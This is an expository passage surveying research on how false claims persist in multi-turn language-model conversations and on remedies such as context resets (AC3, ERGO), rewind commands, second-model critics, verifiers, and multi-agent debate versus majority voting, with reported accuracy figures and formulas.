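Huang and colleagues also estimated how often each kind of error carries over from one answer to the next, which they call context pollution. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 review 729 answers that GPT-5.2 wrote with access to the full conversation, and it flagged 104 (14%). Of these, 39 followed assumptions from an earlier answer instead of the user's latest instruction, 30 reused unsuitable code, and 27 (about 4% of all the answers) repeated a false fact.

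For these three groups, Huang and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length, and Haiku detected no pollution in the new answers. This was close to guaranteed, because Haiku was used to detect errors carried over from earlier answers, and the unrelated text had none to pass on. The result doesn't show that the new answers were true.

Removing a false claim is different from correcting it. For example, Qwen3-4B wrote that *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale* have child narrators, although both narrators are adults. When the user next asked for an abstract of a supplied essay that mentioned neither book, the model listed them again. With its earlier answer removed, it discussed suitable authors, such as Dickens and Twain. Keeping only the previous exchange would not have helped, because that exchange contained the error.

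In another conversation, GPT-5.2 attributed a paper on a US car-scrappage programme to the wrong economists, probably because its first answer had drawn on their work. With the earlier answers removed, it summarised the paper without naming any authors, which eliminated the false claim but still didn't tell the user who wrote it.

### Clearing and rewinding in products

Some products let users remove parts of a conversation themselves. The documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, describes several commands for this. The /clear command starts an empty conversation, although the user can reopen the old one. The /compact command replaces the conversation so far with a summary. The /rewind command lists the user's earlier messages, and the user can return to one of them, edit it and send it again. The user can also choose to summarise only the part of the conversation before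 or after that point. The /branch command copies the session so that the user can try another approach in the copy.

Anthropic presents these tools partly as a way to save space. In its advice on using Claude Code, it warns that a model may forget instructions or make more mistakes as its context fills up. Huang and colleagues note that Codex and Cursor, two other programming tools, also shorten the context, for instance by discarding old tool outputs or summarising early turns.

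Rewinding is the most precise of these commands for removing a false claim. Returning to the message just before the claim removes the claim and anything the model built on it from the model's context, but keeps the earlier conversation. The user has to know where the error began, and loses any good work done after that point. Summarising is less reliable, because the summary may include the claim. The original messages also remain in a saved transcript that Claude can still consult.

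An agent's mistakes can also survive outside the conversation. Claude Code lets the user restore the conversation, the files or both. If the user restores only the conversation, the agent can still read a false claim that it wrote into a code comment. If the user restores only the files, Anthropic notes that the conversation stays in the context, so the agent continues to read its own account of changes that no longer exist. Restoring both may still leave traces, because Claude Code doesn't track files that the agent changed through shell commands, and it usually can't undo edits made by subagents, the helpers to which the agent delegates work.

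## Rebuilding the conversation from the user's messages

Deleting all of a model's earlier answers removes its good work along with its mistakes. A context reset instead replaces the conversation with a new one that can restate whatever is worth keeping. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* presents one such method, AC3 (Agentic Conversation Context Curation). It builds the new context around the user's messages, because the model's errors can't have shaped the user's initial request.

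### How AC3 works

Before the model answers, AC3 calls a language model, which can be the same one, to act as an analyser. The analyser first receives only the user's messages and the system's standing instructions, and writes one up-to-date description of the task. It is prompted to preserve exact numbers, formats and names, use the latest version of any requirement the user has changed, and add no assumptions.

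In a second call, the analyser receives this description together with the whole conversation. It lists which parts of the model's work fit the description and which contradict it. AC3 then edits the context in one of three ways:

- Augment adds the analysis to the end of the conversation and deletes nothing.
- Reset replaces the conversation with a fixed template containing the task description and the work the analyser judged correct, followed by the user's latest message.
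- Rewrite has a language model compose the replacement freely.

Reset and Rewrite act only if the audit finds a problem. On the instructions that Laban and colleagues split over several messages, the audit found one in 94–99% of the turns it examined, so this condition rarely prevented a reset. The default version, Gated Reset, usually skips the first two user turns and resets at most three times per conversation. AC3 adds two or three model calls to each turn it analyses.

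### One conversation through a reset

In one real conversation, a user was trying to build a Java program with Maven. Maven needs a Java Development Kit (JDK), which includes the compiler javac. A Java Runtime Environment (JRE) can only run programs that are already compiled. The chatbot had said that the words "OpenJDK Runtime Environment" in the output of `java -version` meant that the machine had only a JRE. This is wrong, because the same words often appear when a JDK is installed. The user followed the chatbot's advice and then reported that the build was still failing.

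The audit flagged the claim about `java -version` as unreliable but accepted that Maven could not find a compiler and that installing a JDK was a sensible remedy. The rebuilt context kept the correct diagnosis and left out the faulty reasoning. The model then explained that Maven might be using a different version of Java from the one `java -version` reports, and suggested new changes to the project's configuration files.

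When given the full conversation, the model partly repeated its earlier advice. Without its earlier answers, it told the user to install the software again because it had no record of having already given that instruction. AC3's developers describe the example as favourable.

The user had never mentioned javac, so the task description could not have exposed the false claim. The analyser must have rejected it using knowledge in its own weights. AC3 can therefore correct a false fact during the audit, but only if the analyser's weights contain the relevant knowledge.

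### Hard problems and the full set

The main test used the split instructions from Laban and colleagues, in which the user's messages together contain the whole task. GPT-5-mini was both the model and the analyser. Every method started from the same saved conversations and generated only the final answer again. The problems were those that GPT-5-mini had most often failed with the full conversation in view:

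| Right answers (%) | Mathematics | Programming | Database queries | Function calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 60.0 | 15.8 | 4.0 | 34.8 |
| Model's answers omitted | 85.0 | 73.7 | 32.0 | 82.6 |
| Augment | 80.0 | 52.6 | 32.0 | 47.8 |
| Reset | 75.0 | 57.9 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| Gated Reset (mean of three runs) | 80.0 | 64.4 | 38.7 | 61.3 |

Each column covers only 18 to 25 problems. Choosing problems that a model has failed also inflates the gains, because the model failed some of them by chance and would solve them on another attempt anyway. Even so, simply omitting the model's answers beat all three of these AC3 versions on three of the four tasks.

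The mathematics gain may have little to do with the context. In a larger test with three other models, 47% of the analyser's outputs on mathematics contained the answer. On the remaining problems, AC3 gave no measurable gain. In programming and database tasks, the analyser's outputs almost never contained the answer, and the gains remained large.

In a fairer test on all 107 database problems, GPT-5.4-mini got 56.1% right with the full conversation, 69.2% with its earlier answers omitted, and 75.7% with Reset. On all 100 programming problems, Reset raised accuracy from 83% to 92%.

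On the database problems, omission alone produced 13 of the 20 points that Reset gained. The other 6.5 points, which amount to seven problems, may come from gathering the user's scattered requirements into one orderly description. GPT-5.4-mini scored 94.4% when it received the original instruction in a single message. About two thirds of the gap between that score and 56.1% remained after omission, so the model's earlier answers were not the main cause of the gap. The simulated user may have contributed to the gap, since AC3's developers found that it sometimes distorted the instructions when rewording them.

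On another set of hard problems, reset beat the full conversation by 14 to 17 points on average with GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.6. It scored between one point lower and six points higher than omission.

### Resetting when the model becomes uncertain

An older method decides when to reset by measuring the model's uncertainty. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, calculate the entropy of the model's choice at each token:

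H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

where p(v) is the probability of token v and the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and rises as the probability spreads over more candidates. ERGO averages it over each answer. If the average rises by more than a set amount from one answer to the next, the model rewrites all the user's messages as a single prompt, a new session answers that prompt, and the conversation continues from there.

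Khalid and colleagues report that ERGO raised GPT-4o's average score on five tasks from 51.4% to 75.6%. But they took the lower figure from the original experiment by Laban and colleagues instead of rerunning that condition. They also report about one reset for every 51 user messages with GPT-4o. A conversation has about six user messages, so ERGO reset at most about 12% of conversations, which is too few to raise the average score by 24 points. Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gain.

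On Llama-3.1-8B, resets at entropy spikes helped more than resets at random or fixed intervals, which is better evidence that timing matters. But entropy is a poor way to detect false claims that the model makes confidently, because such claims may not raise it.

AC3's developers also ran ERGO on their hard problems. It matched Gated Reset on mathematics (80.0%) but scored lower on programming (43.9%) and database queries (12.0%). They tested the difference between ERGO and AC3 on mathematics and programming, and neither difference was statistically reliable. A related design by Liu and colleagues uses a separate model, the Mediator, to turn ambiguous user messages into explicit instructions.

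### Why faithful summaries did not help

AC3 produces a shorter context and uses extra computation, and either could explain its gains. To check this, its developers had a language model summarise the conversation at each turn, with instructions to preserve the content and not to look for errors. On the full database set, the summaries scored between 47.7% and 53.3%, no better than the 56.1% for the full conversation. On programming, they scored 79–80%, compared with 83% for the full conversation and 92% for Reset. The more computationally intensive version of the summariser used at least 1.6 times as many tokens as Reset.

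None of the 340 examined summaries identified an error by the model. A summary that preserves everything important will also preserve a mistaken assumption, often stated as if it were an established fact.

Summaries can also introduce errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) classifies 26 failed agent runs in which software had summarised the agent's history. In 15 of them, the summary changed the task's meaning when restating it. In five, it included an instruction to report a result nobody had asked for. In the other six, it carried forward one of the agent's earlier choices or presented a partial result as complete.

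Huang and colleagues had found that one-sentence summaries often did better than the full conversation in real chats. The two results are compatible because a single sentence leaves out most of an answer, including many of its errors. An ordinary chat also rarely depends on one exact assumption the way a database query does.

### When the analyser can see the model's answers

The analyser's first step excludes the model's answers entirely. AC3's developers tested whether this matters by letting the extraction step see those answers, using Augment on the hard problems:

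| Right answers (%) | Mathematics | Programming | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction from the user's messages only | 80 | 53 | 32 |
| Extraction with the model's answers in view | 40 | 11 | 8 |
| Extraction and audit in a single call, answers in view | 55 | 21 | 4 |
| No analysis | 60 | 16 | 4 |

When the analyser could see the model's answers, two steps did worse than one on mathematics and programming. This may be because the analyser recorded the model's assumptions as the user's requirements. Suppose a user asks for a list of customers and the model assumes that this means active customers. An analyser that reads the model's query may record "active customers" as a requirement. The audit then checks against that requirement and approves the assumption it should have caught.

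These figures come from single runs on 20, 19 and 25 problems, in which the model gave eight, eight and six fewer correct answers. Accuracy fell on all three tasks, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

In a further test, the analyser saw the whole conversation but was told to note who had stated each requirement, treat the model's interpretations as hypotheses, and write the description from the user's requirements alone. With Augment, accuracy was 40% on mathematics, 13% on programming and 31% on database queries, compared with 80%, 40% and 54% when the software removed the model's answers instead. Reset showed the same pattern. These were also single runs on only about 7 to 13 problems per task, so one problem could move a score by 8 to 14 points.

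This precaution works by limiting what the checker can read. AC3 applies it only to the extraction step, because auditing requires reading the model's work. In a separate run with Augment, the description without the audit scored higher than the full analysis on programming (63% against 53%) and database queries (40% against 32%). The audit may therefore add little when the user's messages contain the whole task.

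### What a reset throws away

To test whether AC3 separates good material from bad, its developers planted one false statement and one true statement of the same form in the model's turns of each of 145 programming and database conversations. In the 126 conversations where they could reliably check for both, Reset removed the false statement 97.6% of the time. It also removed most of the true ones, so it was no better than chance at singling out the false ones.

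Planted statements may stand out more than a model's ordinary mistakes, so the developers also tested 111 passages that models had written themselves in 30 conversations. They generated the final answer repeatedly with and without each passage, and counted a passage as harmful if removing it raised accuracy. Most passages were harmless, but a few mattered a great deal. On average, removing one made almost no difference, but 16 changed accuracy by 25 percentage points or more in one direction or the other. Chance would produce about nine such passages.

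Reset kept only five of the 66 passages in the test. It deleted all seven harmful ones, but also every useful one. Rewrite kept none of the 66. AC3's gains therefore come from discarding the model's side of the conversation and restating the task. A method that finds and repairs only the faulty turn, as *Where Did We Go Wrong?* proposes, would discard less of the conversation if it could identify that turn reliably.

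### When later turns depend on the model's work

A reset does little damage on turns where the user's messages are self-contained. Referential turns are riskier. If a user writes "sharpen sentence 2", the sentence exists only in the model's earlier draft, and a reset preserves it only if the analyser copies it out. In tasks that use tools, the results of the model's searches and tests may also be missing from the user's messages.

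AC3's developers tested this with an agent that fixes customers' phone problems by running diagnostic tools. Three models attempted 19 tasks three times each:

| Tasks completed (%) | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 68.4 | 70.2 | 78.9 |
| Model's answers omitted | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Augment | 47.4 | 50.9 | 57.9 |
| Gated Reset | 57.9 | 57.9 | 71.9 |
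| Rewrite | 47.4 | 57.9 | 66.7 |

Without its earlier turns, the agent had no record of its test results and repeated the same tests until it ran out of steps. No version of AC3 did better than the full conversation. Gated Reset's shortfall could be due to chance, but Augment did significantly worse with all three models. Augment deletes nothing, so the added analysis, rather than lost information, must have hurt its performance. A software fault also put badly formatted text into about half of the analyses, but the one score rechecked after the fault was corrected changed by only 2.3 points.

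A reset also can't undo what an agent has already done. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fill in a grid, such as a weekly plan, by looking up the right value for each square. They stopped the task at 319 points where an agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then took over, with the wrong value still in the grid.

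The new models filled 50% of the next few squares correctly when the history was unedited. When Pakhomov and colleagues changed the history so that the agent seemed to have entered the right value, the figure fell to 44%, even though the right value was there to copy. A truthful note that described the mistake and gave the right value raised the figure to 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length that contained nothing useful.

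A model has no reason to return to a square that its context marks as finished. This explains at most part of the loss, because most of it fell on other squares. The experiment tested a falsified history, not a reset, but a rebuilt context that omits a mistake could also hide the need to repair it. Writing the truthful note also required knowing the right value. In a separate run, a note that named the wrong value without giving the right one had no clear effect.

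The evidence for AC3 in ordinary chats depends on which language model judges the answers, and no people judged them. In real conversations, GPT-5-mini preferred Gated Reset answers to omission answers 86% of the time and to full-conversation answers 84% of the time. GPT-5-mini had also written those answers and done the analysis. A DeepSeek model agreed with its verdicts on 87.5% of a sample. But when four models judged 51 answers written by another model, GPT-5-mini again preferred Gated Reset, while GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.7 all preferred omission.

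### Requirements and facts

Users are the authority on what they want. If a user says a report should cover 2025 and the model has covered 2024, the user's message is enough to show the model is wrong. The message can't settle a disputed fact, such as whether a senator attended Dartmouth, so after a reset, as after deletion, the model has to rely on its own knowledge.

The user's messages can also contain the error. Someone who believes a chatbot's false claim may repeat it in the next question, for instance by asking what Willis Smith studied at Dartmouth. AC3's extraction step has instructions to report what the user said without interpreting it, so it would probably carry the false claim into the new context as part of the task.

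*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) studied false claims that come from the user. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then withdrew it. Seven open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters each answered 500 questions from each of two sets, for 14 pairings of model and question set. A pairing counted as recovered if the model's answers returned to nearly what they had been without the pressure.

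| What followed the false claims | Pairings recovered, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| User asks the model to ignore them | 2 |
| User says they were wrong | 2 |
| Model checks its answer | 3 |
| Neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| Software rebuilds the task | 12 |
| Software removes the conversation | 14 |

Unlike AC3's faithful summaries, the neutral summary was designed to leave out the user's case for the wrong answer. Partial deletion was much less effective. In the five pairings Shnaidman examined closely, removing only the most insistent message left most of the effect in place, and the effect disappeared only when all the messages pressing the false claim were removed. The conversations also contained the model's replies, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's pressure from the model's tendency to stick to what it had said under that pressure.

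In this test, a model recovers when it returns to the answers it gives with no prior conversation, which may be wrong. The published rates imply that the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered only about 49% of one question set and 27% of the other correctly before any pressure. Removing the conversation could at best restore those scores.

Reliable evidence raised accuracy much more. When Shnaidman left the false claims in place and added such evidence, average accuracy was 92.9%, compared with 36.8% when the user only asked the model to ignore the claims. The evidence was a passage based on the answer key, so 92.9% is an upper limit on what a search engine or a document could achieve.

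## A second instance as critic

In Shnaidman's experiment, the model benefited most from evidence it did not already have. When no such evidence is available, a developer can still have another copy of the model, or a different model, judge the claim. This second instance took no part in the conversation, so it should be less committed to what the first instance said.

A critic's independence depends on how it is set up. The same model in a new session has the same weights but none of the earlier conversation. A different model also lacks the conversation and has different weights, though it may have learned from much of the same text. In a debate, several instances answer separately and then read one another's answers, so they are independent only until the exchange begins.

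### The same model in a new session

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether a model finds more errors in a piece of work when reviewing it in a new session. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it planted five errors in each piece, 150 in all, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing features.

The same model reviewed every piece under four conditions, with three runs of each: in the original session, a second time in that session, in a new session with the user's original request, and in a new session with only the piece.

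Song scored the reviews by F1, calculated from the share of reported problems that match a planted error (precision, P) and the share of planted errors that the review reports (recall, R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a piece has five planted errors and a review reports four problems, two of which match planted errors, precision is 50%, recall is 40% and F1 is 44%. A reviewer can't get a high F1 by reporting everything as a problem, because its precision would fall.

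The first version of the paper, from March 2026, reported that a new session with only the piece in view was clearly better than all three alternatives. It based this on tests of the first run alone. When Song later audited the records, 92% of the problem descriptions in one run of same-session reviews turned out to be word for word in the script that had written the result files. Nobody can confirm that those descriptions are unedited model output, so Song excluded the run:

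| F1 (%) | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session, piece only | 37.2 | 25.0 | 23.7 | 28.6 |
| New session, piece and request | 23.8 | 20.8 | 26.9 | 23.8 |
| Original session | 25.7 | 28.6 | excluded | 27.1 |
| Original session, second review | 18.7 | 22.5 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

The new session now averages 28.6% and the original session 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The new session was 11.5 points ahead in the first run and 3.6 points behind in the second. The re-analysis still supported one finding, that reviewing in a new session works better than reviewing a second time in the original one.

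Even the remaining 1.5 points may not come from the change of session, because only the reviewer in the original session could see the user's request. When a reviewer in a new session was also given the request, it scored lower than the one in the original session.

The scoring was also rough. A report could count as a match just for naming the right line, and a correct report of an unplanted error counted as a false alarm. In the first run, 20 of the 30 reviews from the new session were in English, but the scoring software checked them against Korean keywords, so it may have missed some correct reports.

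These results are compatible with the snowball experiments, where GPT-4 only had to answer a direct question about one claim. Song's reviewer had to find the errors itself, and even in a new session it found only 27% of them. The errors were also planted rather than produced by the model's own reasoning in the original conversation, so the model may have had little commitment to them for a new session to remove.

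### A different model

In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had models from two other companies review the same 30 pieces. Some developers already use such reviews, and Song notes that OpenAI released a tool in 2026 that builds them into AI coding assistants.

GPT-5.4 scored about 32%, whether or not it was given the original request. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27–29% and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash 24–27%. None of these scores differed significantly from the 28.6% Claude scored in a new session.

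Claude and GPT-5.4 found partly different errors. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 of the 150 planted errors and GPT-5.4 found 64. Together they found 85 (56.7%), and both models caught 35 of those 85 (41.2%). Two reviews by Claude in new sessions found only 64 errors between them (42.7%).

This comparison favours a second model, but GPT-5.4 may just be a better reviewer. Claude's other two runs found 37 and 29 errors, far fewer than GPT-5.4's 64. On the 29 pieces where Song could make the comparison, two reviews by GPT-5.4 found 76 of 145 errors and one review by each model found 82, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't show whether the benefit comes from using a different model or a more capable one. The 56.7% is also the highest coverage Song found for this pairing, and other combinations of runs went as low as 44.7%.

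If each model's chance of finding an error had been unrelated to the other's, the two reviews would have found about 96 errors together:

150 × (0.373 + 0.427 − 0.373 × 0.427) ≈ 96

They found 85, so the models tended to find the same errors and to miss the same ones. Neither found the other 65.

Another model can also reject true claims. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false alarms to gaps or biases in what they had learned. In 136 of these, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as non-existent. The counts are approximate because software sorted the false alarms by keyword and nobody checked the result. The problem is still plausible, because a reviewer whose training data doesn't cover a recent tool could cause the first model to withdraw a correct statement about it.

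The best reviewer also depended on the material. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with another company's model (30–42%) scored higher than all four with Claude (17–25%). On the programs, Claude in a new session scored highest, at 41%. Song didn't test whether these differences could be due to chance.

### What a checker adds

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied a simple way to use error detection to get better answers. One model, the solver, answers a question, and another, the verifier, accepts or rejects the answer. If the verifier rejects it, the solver tries again from the question alone, so the rejected answer can't bias the new attempt towards the same error.

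They measure the benefit by verifier gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose the solver gets 60 of 100 answers right, and a verifier accepts 54 of the right answers and 12 of the 40 wrong ones. Of the 66 accepted answers, 82% are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver alone. A more lenient verifier that accepts 58 of the right answers and 36 of the wrong ones raises the share only to 62%, a gain of 2 points.

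Gain is more informative than the verifier's own accuracy. If a solver is right 95% of the time, a verifier that accepts every answer is also right 95% of the time, but its gain is zero.

The formula is exact only for a single question that the solver sometimes gets right. Suppose that, in the example, the solver always gets the same 60 questions right and always fails the other 40. The formula still predicts a gain of 22 points, but retrying leaves accuracy at 60%. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairs of solver and verifier, and the predicted gains tracked the measured ones more closely with ten attempts allowed than with three. The formula is therefore useful for comparing pairs, though it may overstate the gain where the solver lacks the knowledge to answer.

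One study tested 37 open models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, somewhat more when it checked those of other models in its family, and most when it checked those of another family. Every verifier's prompt described the answer as a student's. Self-checking therefore helped least even though the model had a fresh context and the claim appeared to be someone else's.

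Lu and colleagues attribute this to verifiers accepting wrong answers that resemble their own. The more similar the solver's and verifier's solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Differences in ability may also contribute, because a strong verifier in this experiment checked many weaker models, which make more mistakes for it to catch.

Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% and 73% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They had probably caught most of the errors they could before a separate check began. The same models verified answers from other model families well.

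As with self-review, the type of question mattered. Gains were larger for mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than for factual questions, which a verifier generally can't check without already having the answer. A second model is therefore most useful against a false factual claim when it has information the first model lacks.

### Mistakes that models share

The more often two models make the same mistakes, the less either can add as a critic of the other. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using published answers to multiple-choice questions. For every pair of models, they took the questions both had got wrong and counted how often both had chosen the same wrong option.

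On about 14,000 questions answered by 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs agreed 42.3% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. So a strong critic from another company helps less than one might expect.

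Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to any reader who doesn't know the answer. Mistakes in the answer key may also inflate the figures. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. This affects accurate models most, because they make few real mistakes.

The agreement weakens a critic, whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models. This overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right if it matched the marking model's own. It also underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong on questions the marking model had answered incorrectly.

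A larger panel has the same problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### Debate against voting

Discussion between copies of a model might help identify the right answer when voting can't. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known form of this idea. Several copies of a model answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning and writes an updated answer. Typically, the software repeats this once or twice, then takes a majority vote.

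In one example, the model is asked how many gems are in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One copy of the model gives the correct answer, 595, and a second copy answers 225. The second copy changes its answer to 560 after reading the first copy's solution, then to 595 after another exchange.

With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds of debate, accuracy rose from 67.0% to 81.8% on arithmetic and from 77.0% to 85.0% on school mathematics. In short biographies of computer scientists, the accuracy score rose from 66.0% to 73.8%. Sometimes every copy began with a wrong answer and the group still ended with the right one, which would be impossible with a vote over the first answers.

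Du and colleagues also tried a majority vote over three separate answers, which scored 69.0% on arithmetic and 81.0% on school mathematics. The comparison was uneven because the debate used nine responses, with three copies each answering once and revising twice. When Huang and colleagues gave both methods the same number of responses on school mathematics, voting scored higher with six responses each (85.3% to 83.2%) and with nine. The second round of revision didn't improve the debate's score.

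Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, made the same comparison with 23 open models, using 100 questions of each kind:

| Right answers (%) | One answer | Debate, nine responses | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.6 |
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic subjects | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Everyday questions | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |

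Debate was better than a single answer wherever there was room to improve, but it never reliably beat the vote and was worse on everyday questions. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, because each copy has to read the others' answers. On biographies, it raised the share of accurate claims only from 54.6% to 55.6%, which could be due to chance.

In Ferreira and colleagues' first analysis, debate looked 1.8 points worse than voting. They traced this to transcripts that had grown too long for the models' context, and the gap closed when they fixed the problem. The same problem may have gone unnoticed in other experiments and made debate look worse than it is.

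Some results slightly favour debate. In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o identified unstated attributes of products with 87.9% accuracy after a debate and 86.7% by a vote, using ten calls each. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites an experiment in which debate was 1.3 points ahead for the same running time, which was within the margin of error. In that experiment, every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model did worse than a single answer from a 70-billion-parameter model of the same family. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found that debate only slightly beat voting on average, because it did better on some questions and worse on others.

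### Why discussion adds so little

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each copy's belief is like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The copy answers by drawing a colour at random. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for every answer it has seen.

Suppose each copy's urn holds ten balls, six of them in the colour of the right answer, so each copy has a 60% chance of answering correctly. If a copy sees five answers, on average three will be right and two wrong. Adding a ball for each answer gives nine balls of the right colour out of 15, which is still 60%. In any one debate the share may rise or fall, but its expected value stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale.

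The conclusion depends on the assumption that copies count answers without judging the arguments for them. If sound arguments were more persuasive than faulty ones, right answers would become more common with each round. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts this model with one by Hu and colleagues, who treat each answer as evidence about an underlying concept and prove that debate can beat a vote under certain conditions. The theories therefore leave open whether the arguments make a difference in practice.

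Choi and colleagues' measurements suggest that they make little. They gave seven sets of questions to five copies of a small model:

| Average score (%) | One answer | Best form of debate | Vote over the first five answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1 | 73.8 | 76.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0 | 69.9 | 72.4 |

The vote used only the answers the copies gave before any discussion, so it also took much less computation. On most sets of questions, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly level from round to round, as the urn model predicts. Discussion can still lower the group's score when average accuracy is level, because a vote works when separate mistakes tend to cancel out, and they cancel less once the copies have influenced one another.

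Choi and colleagues then used the answer key to lock each copy's answer as soon as it was right. After five rounds, Qwen averaged 82.9%, compared with 70.8% in ordinary debate. An answer key had helped GPT-4's self-review in the same way. Without a key, Choi and colleagues tried protecting answers that matched the majority. This raised debate's average to about 76%, just below that of the simple vote.

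### How an exchange spreads an error

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) examined how individual answers change during a debate. They formed ten groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, some with copies of one model and some mixed. For each group, they compared a vote over the first answers with a vote after two rounds of discussion.

On everyday questions, discussion lowered the scores of all ten groups, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. It also lowered seven of the ten scores on academic subjects. The largest drop there, from 40% to 28%, was in a group with one Llama and two copies of the weaker Mistral. Six groups improved on school mathematics, perhaps because a reader can check a calculation more easily than a judgement about everyday life.

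Across the debates, models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. They were most likely to give up a right answer when no other member of the group shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the models that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this did not reliably reduce the harmful changes and sometimes increased them.

An instance in a debate may treat the others' disagreement as evidence even when their reasoning is poor, much as Gemma gave too much weight to an adviser's contradiction in experiments. In *SLMJury* (2026), three copies of Qwen3-4B debated whether answers were correct. When they disagreed at first, faulty arguments led the correct copy to change its verdict 35–40% of the time. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 87.8% to 87.0%, because the copies usually agreed from the start, which ended the debate.

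An instance could also change its answer just because the software asks it to revise, or because its context is longer. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, designed controls for both. They ran teams of ten copies of three small models on difficult mathematics and science questions. Each copy read its teammates' reasoning in one condition, revised its own answer privately in another, and read reasoning about unrelated problems in a third.

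Debate between copies of a model was no more accurate than private revision and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. In the most extreme case, copies adopted the most common answer among their teammates 85.5% of the time. Seeing the work of just two teammates was enough to make conformity common. In some set-ups, the final vote discarded a right answer that a copy had produced, which lowered accuracy by up to 32 percentage points.

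A debate can also strengthen an error that the instances shared from the start. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) examined 100 debates that had ended in a wrong answer. In 65 of them, the instances had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, at least one instance had given the right answer during the debate, but it wasn't selected as the final answer. Since the sample contained only failures, these figures don't show how often debates end in a wrong answer.

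In the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, models changed wrong answers to right ones more often than the reverse. Wynn and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies used different models and questions, and Ferreira and colleagues had also fixed the problem with overlong transcripts. When most of a group began with a wrong answer, groups made up of different models overturned it 63.7% of the time, and groups of identical models did so 42.9% of the time. Nearly all the improvement came from the first exchange.

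Even so, these mixed groups did no better than a vote. Ferreira and colleagues compared debates among 80 groups of three different models with votes over nine separate answers from the same models. The votes averaged 89.4% accuracy and the debates 88.4%. A group's accuracy depended most on how capable its members were, and less on how much they differed.

### Agreement without accuracy

Multiple-choice questions show whether instances agree on an answer, but not how far that answer is from the truth. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured this distance with Fermi questions, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions and measured each error in powers of ten.

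They divided the error of each answer into three parts: the model's average error over all questions, its additional error on the particular question, and a random remainder that changes with every attempt. If A is the variance of the error that belongs to the question and B is the variance of the random remainder, the expected squared error of an average over N separate answers is

(average error)² + A + B/N

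Collecting more answers shrinks only the last term. For a typical model, A made up 90.6% of the combined variance A + B. If the model's average error is zero, going from one answer to 30 reduces the squared error by only about 9%, since 0.906 + 0.094/30 is 0.909. In practice, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that teams of 30 had a typical error only 1.7% smaller than a single copy's, measured by the size of the error instead of its square.

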